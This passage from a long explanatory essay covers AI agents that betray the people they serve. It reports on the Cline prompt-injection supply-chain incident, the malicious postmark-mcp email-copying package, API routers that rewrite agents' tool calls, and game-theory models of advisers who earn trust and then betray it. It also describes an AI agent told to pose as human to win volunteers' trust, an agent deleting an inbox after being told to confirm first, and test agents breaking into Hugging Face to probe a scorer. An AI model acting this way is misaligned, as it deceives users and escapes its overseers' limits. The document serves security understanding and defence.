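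Steering can also begin before the agent recommends anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses a synthetic test to examine assistants that choose their questions to suit a sponsor. For example, an adviser that favours a certain bearing might ask a pump maker how soon it needs delivery but not how long the bearings must last. The pump maker answers truthfully, and the adviser recommends the bearing that best fits the answer. Each step looks reasonable, and the favoured bearing needs no paid boost in the final ranking. The test doesn't measure how much real shoppers lose this way.

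Users can sometimes correct an agent's bias toward sponsored products with a plain request. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a thirty-token instruction from the user, perhaps twenty words, removed this bias in all twelve models tested, except when the sponsored products were harmful.

Advertising money makes a supplier's agent conflicted only if it affects what the agent recommends. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), ChatGPT may show ads below its responses to some users on its Free and Go tiers, and Perplexity states that advertisers cannot pay to appear among its related products. At the other extreme, an adviser that colluded with the bearing supplier over the $8.40 price would be a double agent, because the supplier would gain exactly what the pump maker lost. A general commission falls between these cases and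 may breach a legal duty of loyalty even if the agent breaks no instruction.

### The Cline incident

One attack can involve several of the five cases. On 17 February 2026 someone published an unauthorised release of the command-line version of Cline, an open-source AI coding agent. The release also installed a second agent, OpenClaw. *Clinejection* (Adnan Khan, 2026) describes the weakness, which Khan had discovered and reported. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives Cline's own account.

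The trouble began with a different agent, which Cline's maintainers set up in December 2025. It was based on Anthropic's Claude, and its job was to sort the bug reports and requests that people posted on GitHub, where Cline keeps its code. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it by posting a report, and it could run commands on the machine that hosted it. Khan found that someone could make the agent install software of their choice by putting instructions in a report's title. He told Cline on 1 January, got no useful reply, and published his findings on 9 February.

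Someone else had already used the weakness. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) traces the attack to a report posted on 28 January from an unknown person's account. That person had probably found the method in a test copy of Cline's project that Khan had left public. The sorting agent was a confused deputy, because it had the authority to run software on the machine and the stranger did not. The report's title included an instruction to carry on sorting afterwards.

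The sorting agent could not publish releases, but it shared a store of temporary files with an automated job that built Cline's nightly release and had the publishing credentials. An attacker could put altered files in the store and wait for the job to load them. The job was an ordinary script with no discretion, so it wasn't a software agent, but it was in the same position as an honest agent behind a compromised intermediary because it followed the maintainers' instructions using material that an outsider had corrupted. Bargury concluded with high confidence that the same unknown person took this route and later published the release. Khan wrote only that this had presumably happened.

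Within 30 minutes of Khan's publication, Cline removed the sorting agent and began replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry programmers use to install JavaScript software, and left the exposed one active. The attacker used that stolen token to impersonate Cline's maintainers and publish version 2.3.0. A person carried out this step, so it involved no disloyal agent.

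The new release differed from the last one only in its version number and an added instruction to install OpenClaw. Rizwan reports that the Cline program was identical, so nobody had subverted the Cline agent that developers were using. The confused deputy was now the installer on each developer's machine, which used the developer's authority to install what an outsider had chosen. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes the security firm grith.ai, which called the attack "the supply chain equivalent of confused deputy". The firm says Cline passed the developer's authority to an agent the developer had never evaluated. That is true of the software package, but the Cline agent inside it did not decide to pass on any authority.

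An outsider chose OpenClaw and the machine's owner hadn't asked for it, so it arrived as a planted agent would. But a planted agent also has to serve a rival, and there is no evidence that OpenClaw did. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, warned that OpenClaw's background service could give an attacker lasting access to the machine, including its files and passwords. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, found that the release neither installed nor started that service, and thought the attack had "more the character of a prank". Plate's finding is the better guide to the actual damage because it concerns what the release did, whereas Likhith's warning is mostly about what OpenClaw could do once running.

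Likhith gives a figure of about 4,000 downloads. Accounts of the incident often give 4,000 as the number of affected machines, but one machine can download a package several times. Monitoring by Likhith's company flagged the release after 14 minutes, but Cline took about eight hours to replace it.

There may have been no rival. Bargury thought the evidence fitted a demonstration by a security researcher better than a malicious campaign. The same account had just been testing a project that the software company New Relic had set up for people to attack. The sorting agent and the installer were confused deputies whatever the attacker's motive, because that depends only on whose authority a program uses and for whom. But whether OpenClaw was a planted agent depends on who, if anyone, meant to direct it.

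### Overstepping agents and looser uses of "double agent"

Agents can also exceed their instructions when no rival or other outsider is directing them. Krebs on Security describes how Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, told OpenClaw to confirm before acting and then watched it delete messages in bulk from her inbox. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR later reported that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scorer worked.

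Security vendors often use "double agent" more loosely. Microsoft applies it to agents that are "left unmanaged, mis-permissioned, or manipulated by untrusted input". That includes agents with too many permissions, which are tempting targets but do not yet serve anyone else. In Cyber Magazine (2026), Vasu Jakkal, a former head of security at Microsoft, links double agents to prompt injection.

Unit 42's report *Double Agents*, which The Hacker News (2026) covered in March, uses "double agent" for "a misconfigured or compromised agent" that appears to do its job while secretly copying out data or damaging systems. A misconfigured agent may do harm without any rival, but the researchers tested a true double agent, a malicious one that they built and ran on Vertex AI, Google's platform for deploying agents. Whenever anyone called the agent, it extracted the credentials of the account Google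 had assigned it. That account's default permissions let the researchers read everything in the customer project's cloud storage.

The agent had served the researchers from the start, so the experiment measured how much a planted agent could steal. It did not test whether an outsider could subvert a loyal one. Unit 42 suggests that attackers could get firms to install planted agents by offering them as ready-made productivity tools. After the researchers reported the problem, Google clarified its documentation and recommended that customers supply their own account, restricted to the permissions the agent needs, which would have limited the theft.

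## Earning trust in order to betray it

A double agent can do its damage on the first day, as the one that Unit 42's researchers ran on Google's platform did. The student's adviser waits. Ten years before Turkle's book, economists had a theory of why an enemy would tell the truth for a while and when it would stop.

The theory comes from *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985), in which a receiver has to act on information that only an adviser has. The receiver doesn't know whether the adviser is a friend, who wants what the receiver wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. A promise of loyalty doesn't help the receiver tell them apart, because an enemy would make it too, so an adviser can show that it is reliable only through its actions over repeated dealings.

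Suppose the pump maker asks its adviser agent each week whether bearing prices will rise. If the firm barely trusts the adviser, it will buy only a few extra bearings when the answer is yes, and a lie will do little harm. If it trusts the adviser completely, it may buy a year's supply. An enemy therefore gains by being accurate at first, because trust increases the damage that a later lie can do.

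Sobel also describes when it pays an adviser to cash in on its reputation. In models of this kind, an enemy lies when

*g* > *d*(*V* − *W*),

where *g* is what it gains by lying now instead of telling the truth. *V* is the value of its future dealings if the receiver still trusts it, and *W* is their value once the receiver has found it out. The factor *d*, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of the future to allow for delay and for the chance that the relationship will end anyway.

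For example, suppose a lie moves 5 per cent of an order's value from the pump maker to the rival and always exposes the adviser, so that *W* is zero. The weekly order is usually $8,000, but in one week out of twenty the firm asks about a $400,000 contract instead. From each week to the next, there is a 0.9 chance that the firm keeps the adviser. If the adviser plans to wait for the contract, its prospects at the start of any week are worth

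*V* = 0.05 × $20,000 + 0.95 × 0.9 × *V*,

which makes *V* about $6,900. A lie about the usual order gains $400, much less than the $6,200 or so (0.9 × $6,900) that the adviser would give up, so it tells the truth. When the contract comes, a lie gains $20,000, and the adviser lies. If the firm only ever asked about $8,000 orders, waiting a week would be worth just $360, and the adviser would lie in the first week. The prospect of the large contract is what makes the enemy patient, so a cap on stakes would tend to make its betrayal both earlier and cheaper.

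### Lies that look like mistakes

The example assumes that a friend would always be right, so one lie exposes the adviser, but nobody can always be right about bearing prices. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to advisers whose own information is unreliable, such as insiders and financial gurus whose announcements move share prices. Because an honest forecast can turn out wrong, the public cannot be sure that a wrong forecast was dishonest. An opportunist can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding out.

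Suppose an honest adviser forecasts the direction of prices correctly nine times out of ten, while a disloyal one lies often enough to be right only eight times out of ten. If the pump maker initially considers both kinds equally likely, then after ten forecasts, two of them wrong, it should still put the chance that its adviser is honest at about 39 per cent. After a hundred forecasts with twenty wrong, that chance would fall to about 1 per cent, but a disloyal adviser can lie less often when its reputation starts to suffer.

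Benabou and Laroque concluded that restrictions on trading by insiders may be necessary where truthfulness is hard to verify. Such restrictions remove the profit from lying, so nobody has to detect the lie. The pump maker could similarly refuse advice from any company with a stake in a bearing supplier, though it would first have to find out about the stake.

Suspicion can also distort honest advice. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) considers an adviser who wants exactly what the decision maker wants but worries about seeming biased. She may lie to protect her reputation, and if she cares about it enough, her advice conveys no information. Similarly, if the company supplying an honest adviser agent loses its contract whenever the agent recommends an expensive bearing, the agent has an incentive to recommend a cheap one even when the expensive one is better.

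### The spy who seems not to know

A rival that can read an agent's messages can exploit them without giving any advice. It could undercut every bid the pump maker makes, but the firm would soon suspect a leak. In their draft paper *Intelligence Breakthroughs*, Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) study when a spy in this position should use what it knows. They begin with the tennis player Andre Agassi, who could predict an opponent's serve. He said the hardest part was hiding this, so he ignored what he knew for most of a match and used it only on chosen points.

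In each round of their model, a target learns which of two equally likely situations it is in and sends a message about it. A spy may or may not be able to read the message. A spy who can't read it moves cautiously, halfway between the two extremes, while one who can may move boldly towards one extreme, which reveals that it has been listening. The target can mislead a listening spy with a false message, but sending one lowers the target's own payoff by *c*, on a scale where the spy's most damaging move lowers it by 1.

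Let *p* be the target's estimate of the chance that the spy is listening. If *p* is no higher than *c*, false messages aren't worth sending, so the target sends only true ones and a listening spy strikes for certain. If *p* is well above *c*, the target sends some false messages, and the spy sometimes strikes and sometimes pretends to know nothing. Suppose *p* is 0.5 and a listening spy would strike one time in five. A round without a strike then lowers *p* to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5), or about 0.44. As *p* falls, the target sends false messages less often, which makes striking more attractive to the spy.

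The target is right to relax a little after each quiet round, but a run of quiet rounds does not show that nobody is listening. An exposed spy also keeps some of its advantage. Because false messages lower the target's payoff, the target still tells the truth with probability (1 + *c*)/2, or 60 per cent if *c* is 0.2.

Unlike Sobel's enemy, who wants a reputation for reliability, the spy in Bils and colleagues' model wants to seem ignorant. An email tool that secretly copies messages, as postmark-mcp did, would give a rival the access it needs. The model's assumption that any bold move exposes the spy is too strong, since a competitor that undercuts one bid may just have guessed well. Bils and colleagues plan to relax this assumption, and mention the breaking of the Enigma code as a case it doesn't fit.

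### A five-round example

Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, worked through an example of a disloyal candidate for a post, closely based on earlier work by the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson. A board fills the post one round at a time. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 to the board each round. A more able candidate is worth 1 in a round when he behaves well and 0 when he behaves badly. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that he is loyal, in which case he always behaves well.

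If the able candidate is disloyal, he prefers to behave badly but also wants the post. He gets 2 from behaving well in the post and 3 from behaving badly, compared with 0 and 1 outside it. If there were only one round, the board would expect a payoff of 1/3 from the able candidate and would choose the safe one.

With five rounds, it is easiest to work backward from the last. In the fifth round a disloyal candidate has no reputation left to protect, so he behaves badly. In the fourth, he can behave badly for 3 and then get 1 outside the post, a total of 4. Behaving well also brings 4, because he gets 2 now and an even chance of keeping the post, which makes the fifth round worth 2 on average. He is therefore willing to choose by coin toss. In the third round, behaving badly would bring 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 and behaving well 2 + 4 = 6, so he behaves well. The same reasoning applies to the first two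 rounds.

Either kind of candidate would behave well in the first three rounds, so the board learns nothing from them and still thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the candidate is loyal. Good behaviour in the fourth round raises this to one half, because every loyal candidate but only half of the disloyal ones would behave well in it. The board now finds the two candidates equally attractive, so it too can toss a coin, which gives the disloyal candidate his half chance of keeping the post.

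Hiring the able candidate is rational even though he is probably disloyal. The board gets 3 from the first three rounds. It expects 2/3 from the fourth, because there is a 1/3 chance that he is loyal and a 1/3 chance that he is disloyal but behaves well because of the coin flip. It expects 0.5 from the fifth, for a total of about 4.17, compared with 2.5 from choosing the safe candidate every time.

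The student assumed that good advice would mislead the user about the adviser's loyalty. But the board relies on the candidate for three rounds without becoming more confident of his loyalty, because it knows that a disloyal candidate would wait before betraying it. A principal can therefore sensibly depend on an agent it suspects.

The example assumes a mild betrayal, though, which only makes one round worthless. Suppose the board instead loses *D* when it is betrayed. If the candidate behaved as before and the board chose the safe candidate for the last round, the board's expected total would be 4.17 − *D*/3, which is still above 2.5 for any *D* below 5. But a board with more to lose needs more confidence in the candidate to hire him in the later rounds, so he has less to gain by waiting and betrays it sooner.

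To hire him for a round, the board now needs the chance of good behaviour in that round to be at least *k* = (0.5 + *D*)/(1 + *D*). Working backwards again shows that, with *n* rounds left, it hires him if the chance that he is loyal is above *k*ⁿ. When *D* is zero, *k* is one half, as in the original example. Larger losses change the outcome as follows:

| Loss from a betrayal (*D*) | Opening rounds in which even a disloyal candidate behaves well | Board's expected total |
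|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4.17 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.63 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.08 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.50 |

Once *D* passes about 1.5, the board does no better than if it always chose the safe candidate. *D* could be much higher for the pump maker. If a loyal adviser saves it $400 a round, a safe source saves it $200, and a betrayal costs it $20,000, *D* is 50. The firm should then be about 95 per cent sure of the adviser's loyalty before using it for five rounds. For a hundred rounds, it would need to be only about 37 per cent sure, because a disloyal adviser would have more good rounds to lose by betraying the firm early.

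These figures depend on the disloyal adviser wanting to keep its job. Salonen and Wiberg suggest that a good salary may keep potentially revolutionary but effective people silent for a very long time, without changing their ideology. A firm that pays its adviser a generous fee may similarly get good advice for a long time. But no fee helps in a round that both sides know is the last, and a firm creates such a round by announcing when it will replace the adviser.

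### The con-man attack

The board works out what a disloyal candidate would do, but software agents that keep a trust score, like Calvin's mail agent, usually just raise it after a good experience and lower it after a bad one. A rival that understands the scoring can exploit it repeatedly.

Salehi-Abari and White, in *Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed Agent Systems* (2009), called this the con-man attack. The con-man cooperates a fixed number of times, defects once, and then repeats the cycle. In their example, a baker called Carol doubles her daily flour order from 50 to 100 kilograms after ten good deliveries from her supplier, Bob. The next day, Bob sends her poor flour at the same price. Carol notices and goes back to 50 kilograms, but after ten more good deliveries she doubles her order again.

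The two computer scientists tested three published methods of scoring trust. One, by Yu and Singh, uses a score *T* between −1 and 1 that starts at 0. When *T* is zero or above, a cooperation changes it to

*T* + *a*(1 − *T*),

and when *T* is positive, a defection changes it to

(*T* − *b*)/(1 − *m*),

where *m* is the smaller of *T* and *b*. Similar formulas apply to negative scores. Salehi-Abari and White set the gain *a* to 0.05 and the loss *b* to 0.5, which seems cautious because trust grows slowly and falls quickly.

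Suppose the con-man cooperates 20 times before each defection. The first 20 cooperations raise the victim's trust score to 0.64, and the defection lowers it to 0.28. The second cycle raises it to 0.74 and then lowers it to 0.49, and the third raises it to 0.82 and then lowers it to 0.63. After three betrayals, the victim trusts the con-man almost as much as it did just before the first.

This happens because 20 cooperations multiply the remaining distrust, 1 − *T*, by about 0.36 (0.95 for each one), while a defection doubles it if the score was at least 0.5. A whole cycle therefore multiplies distrust by about 0.72, so the score moves closer to 1 each time. With these settings, 14 cooperations per defection are enough for trust to keep growing.

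The simulations ran for 400 interactions each, with 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 cooperations before each defection. Under Yu and Singh's rule, the con-man ended up trustworthy in the runs with more than 10. The other two methods, Regret and FIRE, did no better:

| Cooperations before each defection | Trust under Regret | Lowest trust under FIRE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
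| 30 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

Regret and FIRE both average past ratings, counting a cooperation as 1 and a defection as −1, and give recent ratings more weight. The weighting makes almost no difference to Regret's score here, since a plain average of 20 cooperations and one defection is also 0.90. FIRE halves a rating's weight every five interactions, so the latest rating counts for about 13 per cent of the total. A single defection therefore cannot lower a perfect FIRE score below about 0.74, however much damage it did.

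Salehi-Abari and White saw the same weakness in eBay's ratings, where a seller could ship 980 good microphones and 20 faulty ones every month and still have a rating above 90 per cent.

Their remedy changes the gain and the loss as well as the score, so that after each defection, later cooperation earns less trust and later defections lose more. If the rule uses the score of 0.64 from just before the first betrayal, that betrayal halves the gain to 0.025 and raises the loss from 0.5 to about 0.62. Later cooperation slowly restores the gain, but never above its original value. In the simulations, this version recognised the con-man whatever the length of his cycle, though it took longer when he cooperated more between defections.

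In a follow-up, *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents*, Salehi-Abari and White (2010) proved more generally that a con-man can always choose a cycle that lets him exploit Yu and Singh's method, Regret, FIRE and a family of probabilistic methods indefinitely. No fixed cycle lets him exploit the adaptive method forever, because each time he has to cooperate more to regain the same trust. According to their technical report, *A Mathematical Analysis of Computational Trust Models*, a con-man has to know the settings of Yu and Singh's method to exploit it, but he can exploit Regret without knowing its settings.

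The adaptive method is harsh on honest agents that make mistakes. After 400 interactions with a con-man who cooperated 20 times per defection, the loss had risen to 0.999 and the gain had fallen almost to zero. The con-man would need about 650 cooperations in a row to restore half of the original gain. An honest adviser that makes one bad mistake in every 21 answers would get the same treatment, because the method doesn't account for the reason behind a defection.

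The remedy also does not prevent the first betrayal. Salehi-Abari and White say they do not try to identify a con-man before he defects, because nobody can be sure that a cooperative partner will stay cooperative. Their method would help a principal who can survive several small betrayals, but the student's rival needs only one.

### Whether language models extend such trust

Formulas determine what the agents in these simulations trust. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, in *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2026), tested whether one language model can win another's trust through conversation. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, and paired each model only with a copy of itself.

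The researchers tried to build trust in three ways. In the first, the two copies made small talk for three turns each. In the second, the researchers gave the trusting copy a prewritten friendly conversation. In the third, its standing instructions described an existing relationship, such as a long collaboration. They also combined these instructions with small talk.

They then measured trust in three ways:

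- *Stated trust.* The model answered an 18-item questionnaire that psychologists use with people in close relationships. It asks how dependable and predictable the partner is and how much faith the model has in it.
- *Investment.* The model decided how much of a budget of $10, $1,000 or $100,000 to entrust to its partner, who could choose to return some of the proceeds.
- *Persuasion.* The partner challenged the model's answer to a disputed question, such as whether the moon has an atmosphere, or to a comparison of two politicians. The researchers recorded whether the model changed its answer.

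The clearest result comes from the persuasion test, where every way of building trust made models easier to persuade. The challenge to a given answer used the same words in every condition, so better arguments can't explain the difference. Averaged over the three models, small talk raised the rate of changed answers by roughly 16 to 18 percentage points on the disputed questions and by 5 to 10 points on the politicians. The style of small talk made little difference, and the partner needed no instructions on how to build rapport.

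When investing, however, models tended to entrust a smaller share of the budget when more money was at stake, even before any attempt to win their trust. With larger budgets, attempts to build trust made DeepSeek-V3 invest less.

Models' questionnaire answers about trust were a poor guide to how they acted. Buyl and colleagues compared 24 versions of their trust-building tactics to see whether those that raised one measure also raised the others. The questionnaire's three parts had correlations of −0.34 to 0.13 with the two persuasion tasks, and −0.54 to −0.27 with investment from the $1,000 budget. The tactics that most increased stated trust therefore tended, if anything, to reduce investment. A firm that asks its purchasing agent how much it trusts an adviser will learn little about how easily the adviser could sway the agent.

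These experiments don't test the student's story directly, because the partner never gave a run of good advice and no model kept any memory beyond a single session. All three models also date from 2024. Every style of small talk worked about equally well, so a friendly exchange may simply make a model more agreeable, whether or not this amounts to trust. Even so, if a few pleasant messages already help, a rival might not need months of accurate advice to influence another firm's agent. The rival would still have to find a decision where changing the agent's opinion costs the firm money.

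### Trust placed by people

People may be easier to win over than a purchasing agent with a fixed scoring rule. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studies romance-baiting scams, in which criminals befriend someone online and later steer them into a fake investment. It compares how well a human and an AI agent could earn trust over a week.

The researchers told 22 volunteers that they would get to know two people by text message. One partner was in fact an agent, running mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and instructed to deny being an AI. It delayed its replies, added small typing errors, kept summaries of earlier days and restarted conversations that had gone quiet. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. Both kinds of partner followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks, but kept the conversations platonic.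 The volunteers spent at least 15 minutes a day with each partner.

On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI agent persuaded 46 per cent of volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18 per cent (about four). Volunteers also reported more trust in the agent overall. The difference was clearest for emotional trust. It was weaker, and not statistically significant, for perceived reliability, which is closer to the kind of trust a firm places in an adviser.

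The gap in compliance comes down to about six people, so it is less secure than it looks from the percentages. If the two kinds of partner were equally persuasive, a gap this large would arise by chance between 3 and 18 per cent of the time, depending on how many volunteers complied with both. The requests also differed. The agent recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, and some volunteers may have had more use for the first. Real scammers have much more practice than the human partners did. In *AI Outperforms Humans at Building Trust for Online Scams*, Gross reports Anthropic's reply that the study used an older Claude model and that newer ones undergo additional testing intended to reduce deceptive behaviour.

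The volunteers also thought they were talking to a person, so the study provides little evidence of how much people trust a program when they know it is one. It shows that an AI agent can keep up a false identity for a week and then get some people to do what it asks. A few volunteers suspected the agent at some point, but nearly all of them decided it was human. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mostly to hindsight.

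The scams themselves resemble the student's plot more closely than the experiment does. Gressel and colleagues interviewed five victims and 145 insiders, most of them trafficking survivors whom the gangs had forced to work. In one operation of about 300 people, 87 per cent of the staff found targets and befriended them, often over weeks or months. Once a victim trusted the scammer, senior staff took over and introduced the investment platform. Victims first saw small gains and could often withdraw real money, which made the platform seem genuine. The scammers then pressed them to invest much larger sums.

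Insiders reported that the gangs already used language models in their work. The researchers ran romance-baiting conversations through harmful-content filters from OpenAI, Google and Meta, which flagged none of them. A scammer's friendly message can be identical to a friend's, so a filter that checks only for harmful text cannot detect the scam until the scammer asks for money.

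## Dependence on a compromised intermediary

The romance-baiting gangs spend weeks befriending each victim. A rival that controls something an agent depends on can skip that work. Even if the agent is loyal, competent and suspicious of every adviser, the rival can read and perhaps change any of the agent's mail that passes through the rival's program.

The pump maker's purchasing agent could depend on several intermediaries. One outside program may fetch and send its mail, another may place its orders, and a separate company may carry text between the harness and the language model. None of them gives advice or chooses a supplier, so the firm has little reason to think about whether it trusts them.

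### Silent collection and the chosen strike

A rival can use a compromised intermediary for silent collection, copying what passes through without changing it. The rival can also use the intermediary for a strike, altering or blocking something at a chosen moment, such as by changing the delivery address on the largest order of the year.

A strike leaves a mismatch that somebody may notice. The bearings go to the wrong address, the supplier's copy of the order differs from the firm's, and a warehouse manager calls to ask where the bearings are. With silent collection, every order arrives as the agent placed it, so the firm could check all of the agent's work and find no errors. The harm appears elsewhere, perhaps as a competitor's slightly lower bid, which the firm may blame on bad luck. The rival gives itself away mainly by using what it has learned, as in the model of the spy who seems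 not to know, and it can decide how often to do that.

A rival can also use the information it collects to prepare an attack. The weakest premise of the student's scenario was that the rival could choose a damaging moment, since an adviser can't see its client's order book. But a mail tool carries much of the same information, so whoever controls it can tell when an important contract is coming.

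Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, shows how long silent collection can last. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the firm, and for decades it sold foreign governments machines whose codes the two agencies could break. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Greg Miller, *The Washington Post*, 2020) describes the operation, drawing on the agencies' internal histories. More than 120 countries bought the machines, which enciphered messages that the intended recipients could read, so customers saw nothing wrong in daily use. Suspicion grew when the owners used what they had read. In 1986 President Reagan's remarks about Libya's part in the bombing of a Berlin nightclub suggested that the United States was reading Libyan messages. Iran, another customer, became more suspicious but kept using the machines for years. The BND left the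 operation in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018.

### The postmark-mcp package

Postmark is a service that firms use to send email from their software. In September 2025 a developer published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm. It let an AI agent send email through the user's Postmark account and look up delivery figures. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the problem, the developer had copied the code from Postmark's genuine server of the same name on GitHub. Postmark had not yet published its own server on npm, so a programmer who looked for the name there found the copy.

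The early versions worked as users expected, but version 1.0.16 added one line that put an outside address in the blind-copy field of outgoing mail. *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails*, by Snyk, another security company, compares versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18 and finds no other notable change. Neither the recipients nor the agent could see the blind copy. In the code that Snyk prints, the tool returns an accurate confirmation that the message was sent, with its number, recipient and subject. The code for release 1.0.18 also gives agents the server's version as 1.0.0, so an agent that recorded the version would not have noticed the update.

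Koi wrote that the line copied every email, but the code in Snyk's article copies only freshly written messages, not those based on a template. This exception would have done little to protect the pump maker, whose negotiations with suppliers would be freshly written.

Nobody has measured how many organisations had their email copied. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that about 20 per cent were in active use, which gave 300 organisations. If each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, the developer received 3,000 to 15,000 copies a day. Only the download count was observed. The number of victims could be well below 300 because, as with Cline's unauthorised release, one machine can account for several downloads and automated scanners fetch new packages too. Koi also has a commercial interest in the estimate, since it sells a product that blocks such packages.

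Postmark said that it had nothing to do with the package, had not published an MCP server on npm before the incident, and had found no effect on its own service. It told users to remove the package, check their email logs for suspicious activity and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email. The blind copies had gone out through the victims' own Postmark accounts, so the package's author could not erase them from the logs. The developer did not answer when Koi contacted him, but he deleted the package from npm. Copies that firms had already installed kept running.

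### What fifteen clean versions prove

Postmark said the attacker "built trust over 15 versions". Koi described developers recommending the tool to their teams and warned that a package can be legitimate for months before it becomes malware. A reader of these accounts would naturally picture a patient double agent like the student's.

The dates don't fit that picture, because the clean period lasted less than three days. In Snyk's timeline, version 1.0.0 appeared on 15 September 2025 and version 1.0.18 on 17 September. Snyk gives no date for 1.0.16, but it must fall between the two. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* dates the update that Koi flagged to 17 September. Snyk's article opens by dating the change to 25 September, which contradicts its own timeline and is probably the day the news came out. Even on that date, the package would have been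 only ten days old. Koi's remark about months was a general warning, though it is easy to read as the history of this package.

Users must have trusted postmark-mcp for reasons other than long experience with it. It carried the name of a company they already dealt with. Koi found that the developer was a software engineer in Paris who used his real name and had many legitimate projects on GitHub, and Snyk counted 31 other npm packages under his account. He may have spent years building his reputation through that other work.

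The version count is very weak evidence of loyalty. The publisher decides when to raise the number, so fifteen versions can represent five years of use or two days of small corrections. As with the disloyal candidate's first three rounds, a loyal or disloyal publisher would have behaved well during those two days, because forgoing two days of mail from a handful of early users is a small sacrifice.

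A longer record would be better evidence, since a thief loses more by waiting, but software differs from human advisers in that each release replaces the program. The good behaviour of version 1.0.15 is evidence only about that version. A firm that always installed the newest release would have given its mail to a program that nobody had any experience of. It could have kept an honest mail tool by reading the code of version 1.0.15 and refusing automatic updates.

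### Routers between an agent and its model

An agent may also reach its language model through an intermediary such as an API router, which accepts requests for many models at one address and forwards each to a provider that runs the model. The router gives the user one account and one bill, can switch to another provider when the usual one fails, and may charge less than the provider does. Some customers use routers because a provider doesn't serve their country.

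When a harness contacts a provider directly, encryption protects the text all the way to the provider. With a router, the encrypted connection ends at the router, which decrypts the request, decides where to send it and opens a second encrypted connection to the provider. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the whole exchange is readable inside the router by design. Because the harness resends the accumulated text at every step, the router receives the firm's instructions, the suppliers' quotations and any password that has appeared in that text.

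The model's reply returns through the same router. Suppose the model outputs a tool request to order 1,000 bearings from the cheapest supplier. The router can substitute another supplier's name and keep the request correctly formatted. The harness runs the tool requests it receives, so it places the altered order with the firm's full authority. If the tool runs commands on a programmer's computer, as a coding agent's usually does, an altered request can give the rival control of that computer.

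The harness can't detect the change because it never had the original reply to compare with, and the encryption proves only that the text came from the router. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) found that no provider enforces a cryptographic check between the model and the customer. Testing the model wouldn't help either because, unlike in a prompt injection, the model made a good request and the router replaced it. The router also carries the next request, so it could restore the original wording before the model reads the history.

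A customer may not know how many routers handle their traffic. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post based on the full text of Liu and colleagues' paper, repeats their example of a developer who buys access from a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The reseller gets it from an aggregator, which goes through the large routing service OpenRouter. The developer chose only the reseller, but all three can read and change the traffic. If 2 per cent of routers were malicious, a chain of three independent routers would have about a 6 per cent chance of including a malicious one.

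### What researchers found on the router market

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid routers and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They opened an account on each and ran a coding agent through it in a sealed test environment, where they executed every tool request that came back and recorded the results. They also let the routers carry planted credentials that no honest party had any reason to use.

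| Behaviour observed | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into tool requests | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of a planted Amazon cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

The overall injection rate was about 2 per cent. It is unclear whether paid routers are safer, since one case in 28 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1 to 18 per cent. The sample came mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities and excluded routers that large firms buy under contract, so the 2 per cent rate should not be applied to those routers.

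One of the two conditional routers behaved properly for the first 50 requests. The other attacked only when the agent was running without human approval on a Rust or Go programming project. A customer who tried out either router with a short test would miss the attack. The 50 good replies resembled the student's run of good advice on a smaller scale, though they served to pass an inspection rather than to win reliance. Liu and colleagues could also have missed routers whose conditions their tests never met.

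The credential results understate silent data collection, because a planted credential exposes theft only when someone uses it. The test would miss a router that copied the credential and stored it for later, or one whose owner was interested only in price negotiations. The 17 cases also don't identify the thief, who could have been further along the chain than the router under test.

The honest operator of a routing service can pass customers' traffic to a stranger without realising. Liu and colleagues set up decoy routers with weak security. Other people's services began sending traffic through the decoys, which handled about 2 billion tokens (the short pieces of text by which providers bill). Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports more than 40,000 attempts at unauthorised access. The traffic included 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex and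 exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running tool requests without asking a person, so a single altered reply would have been enough to run a command on the user's machine.

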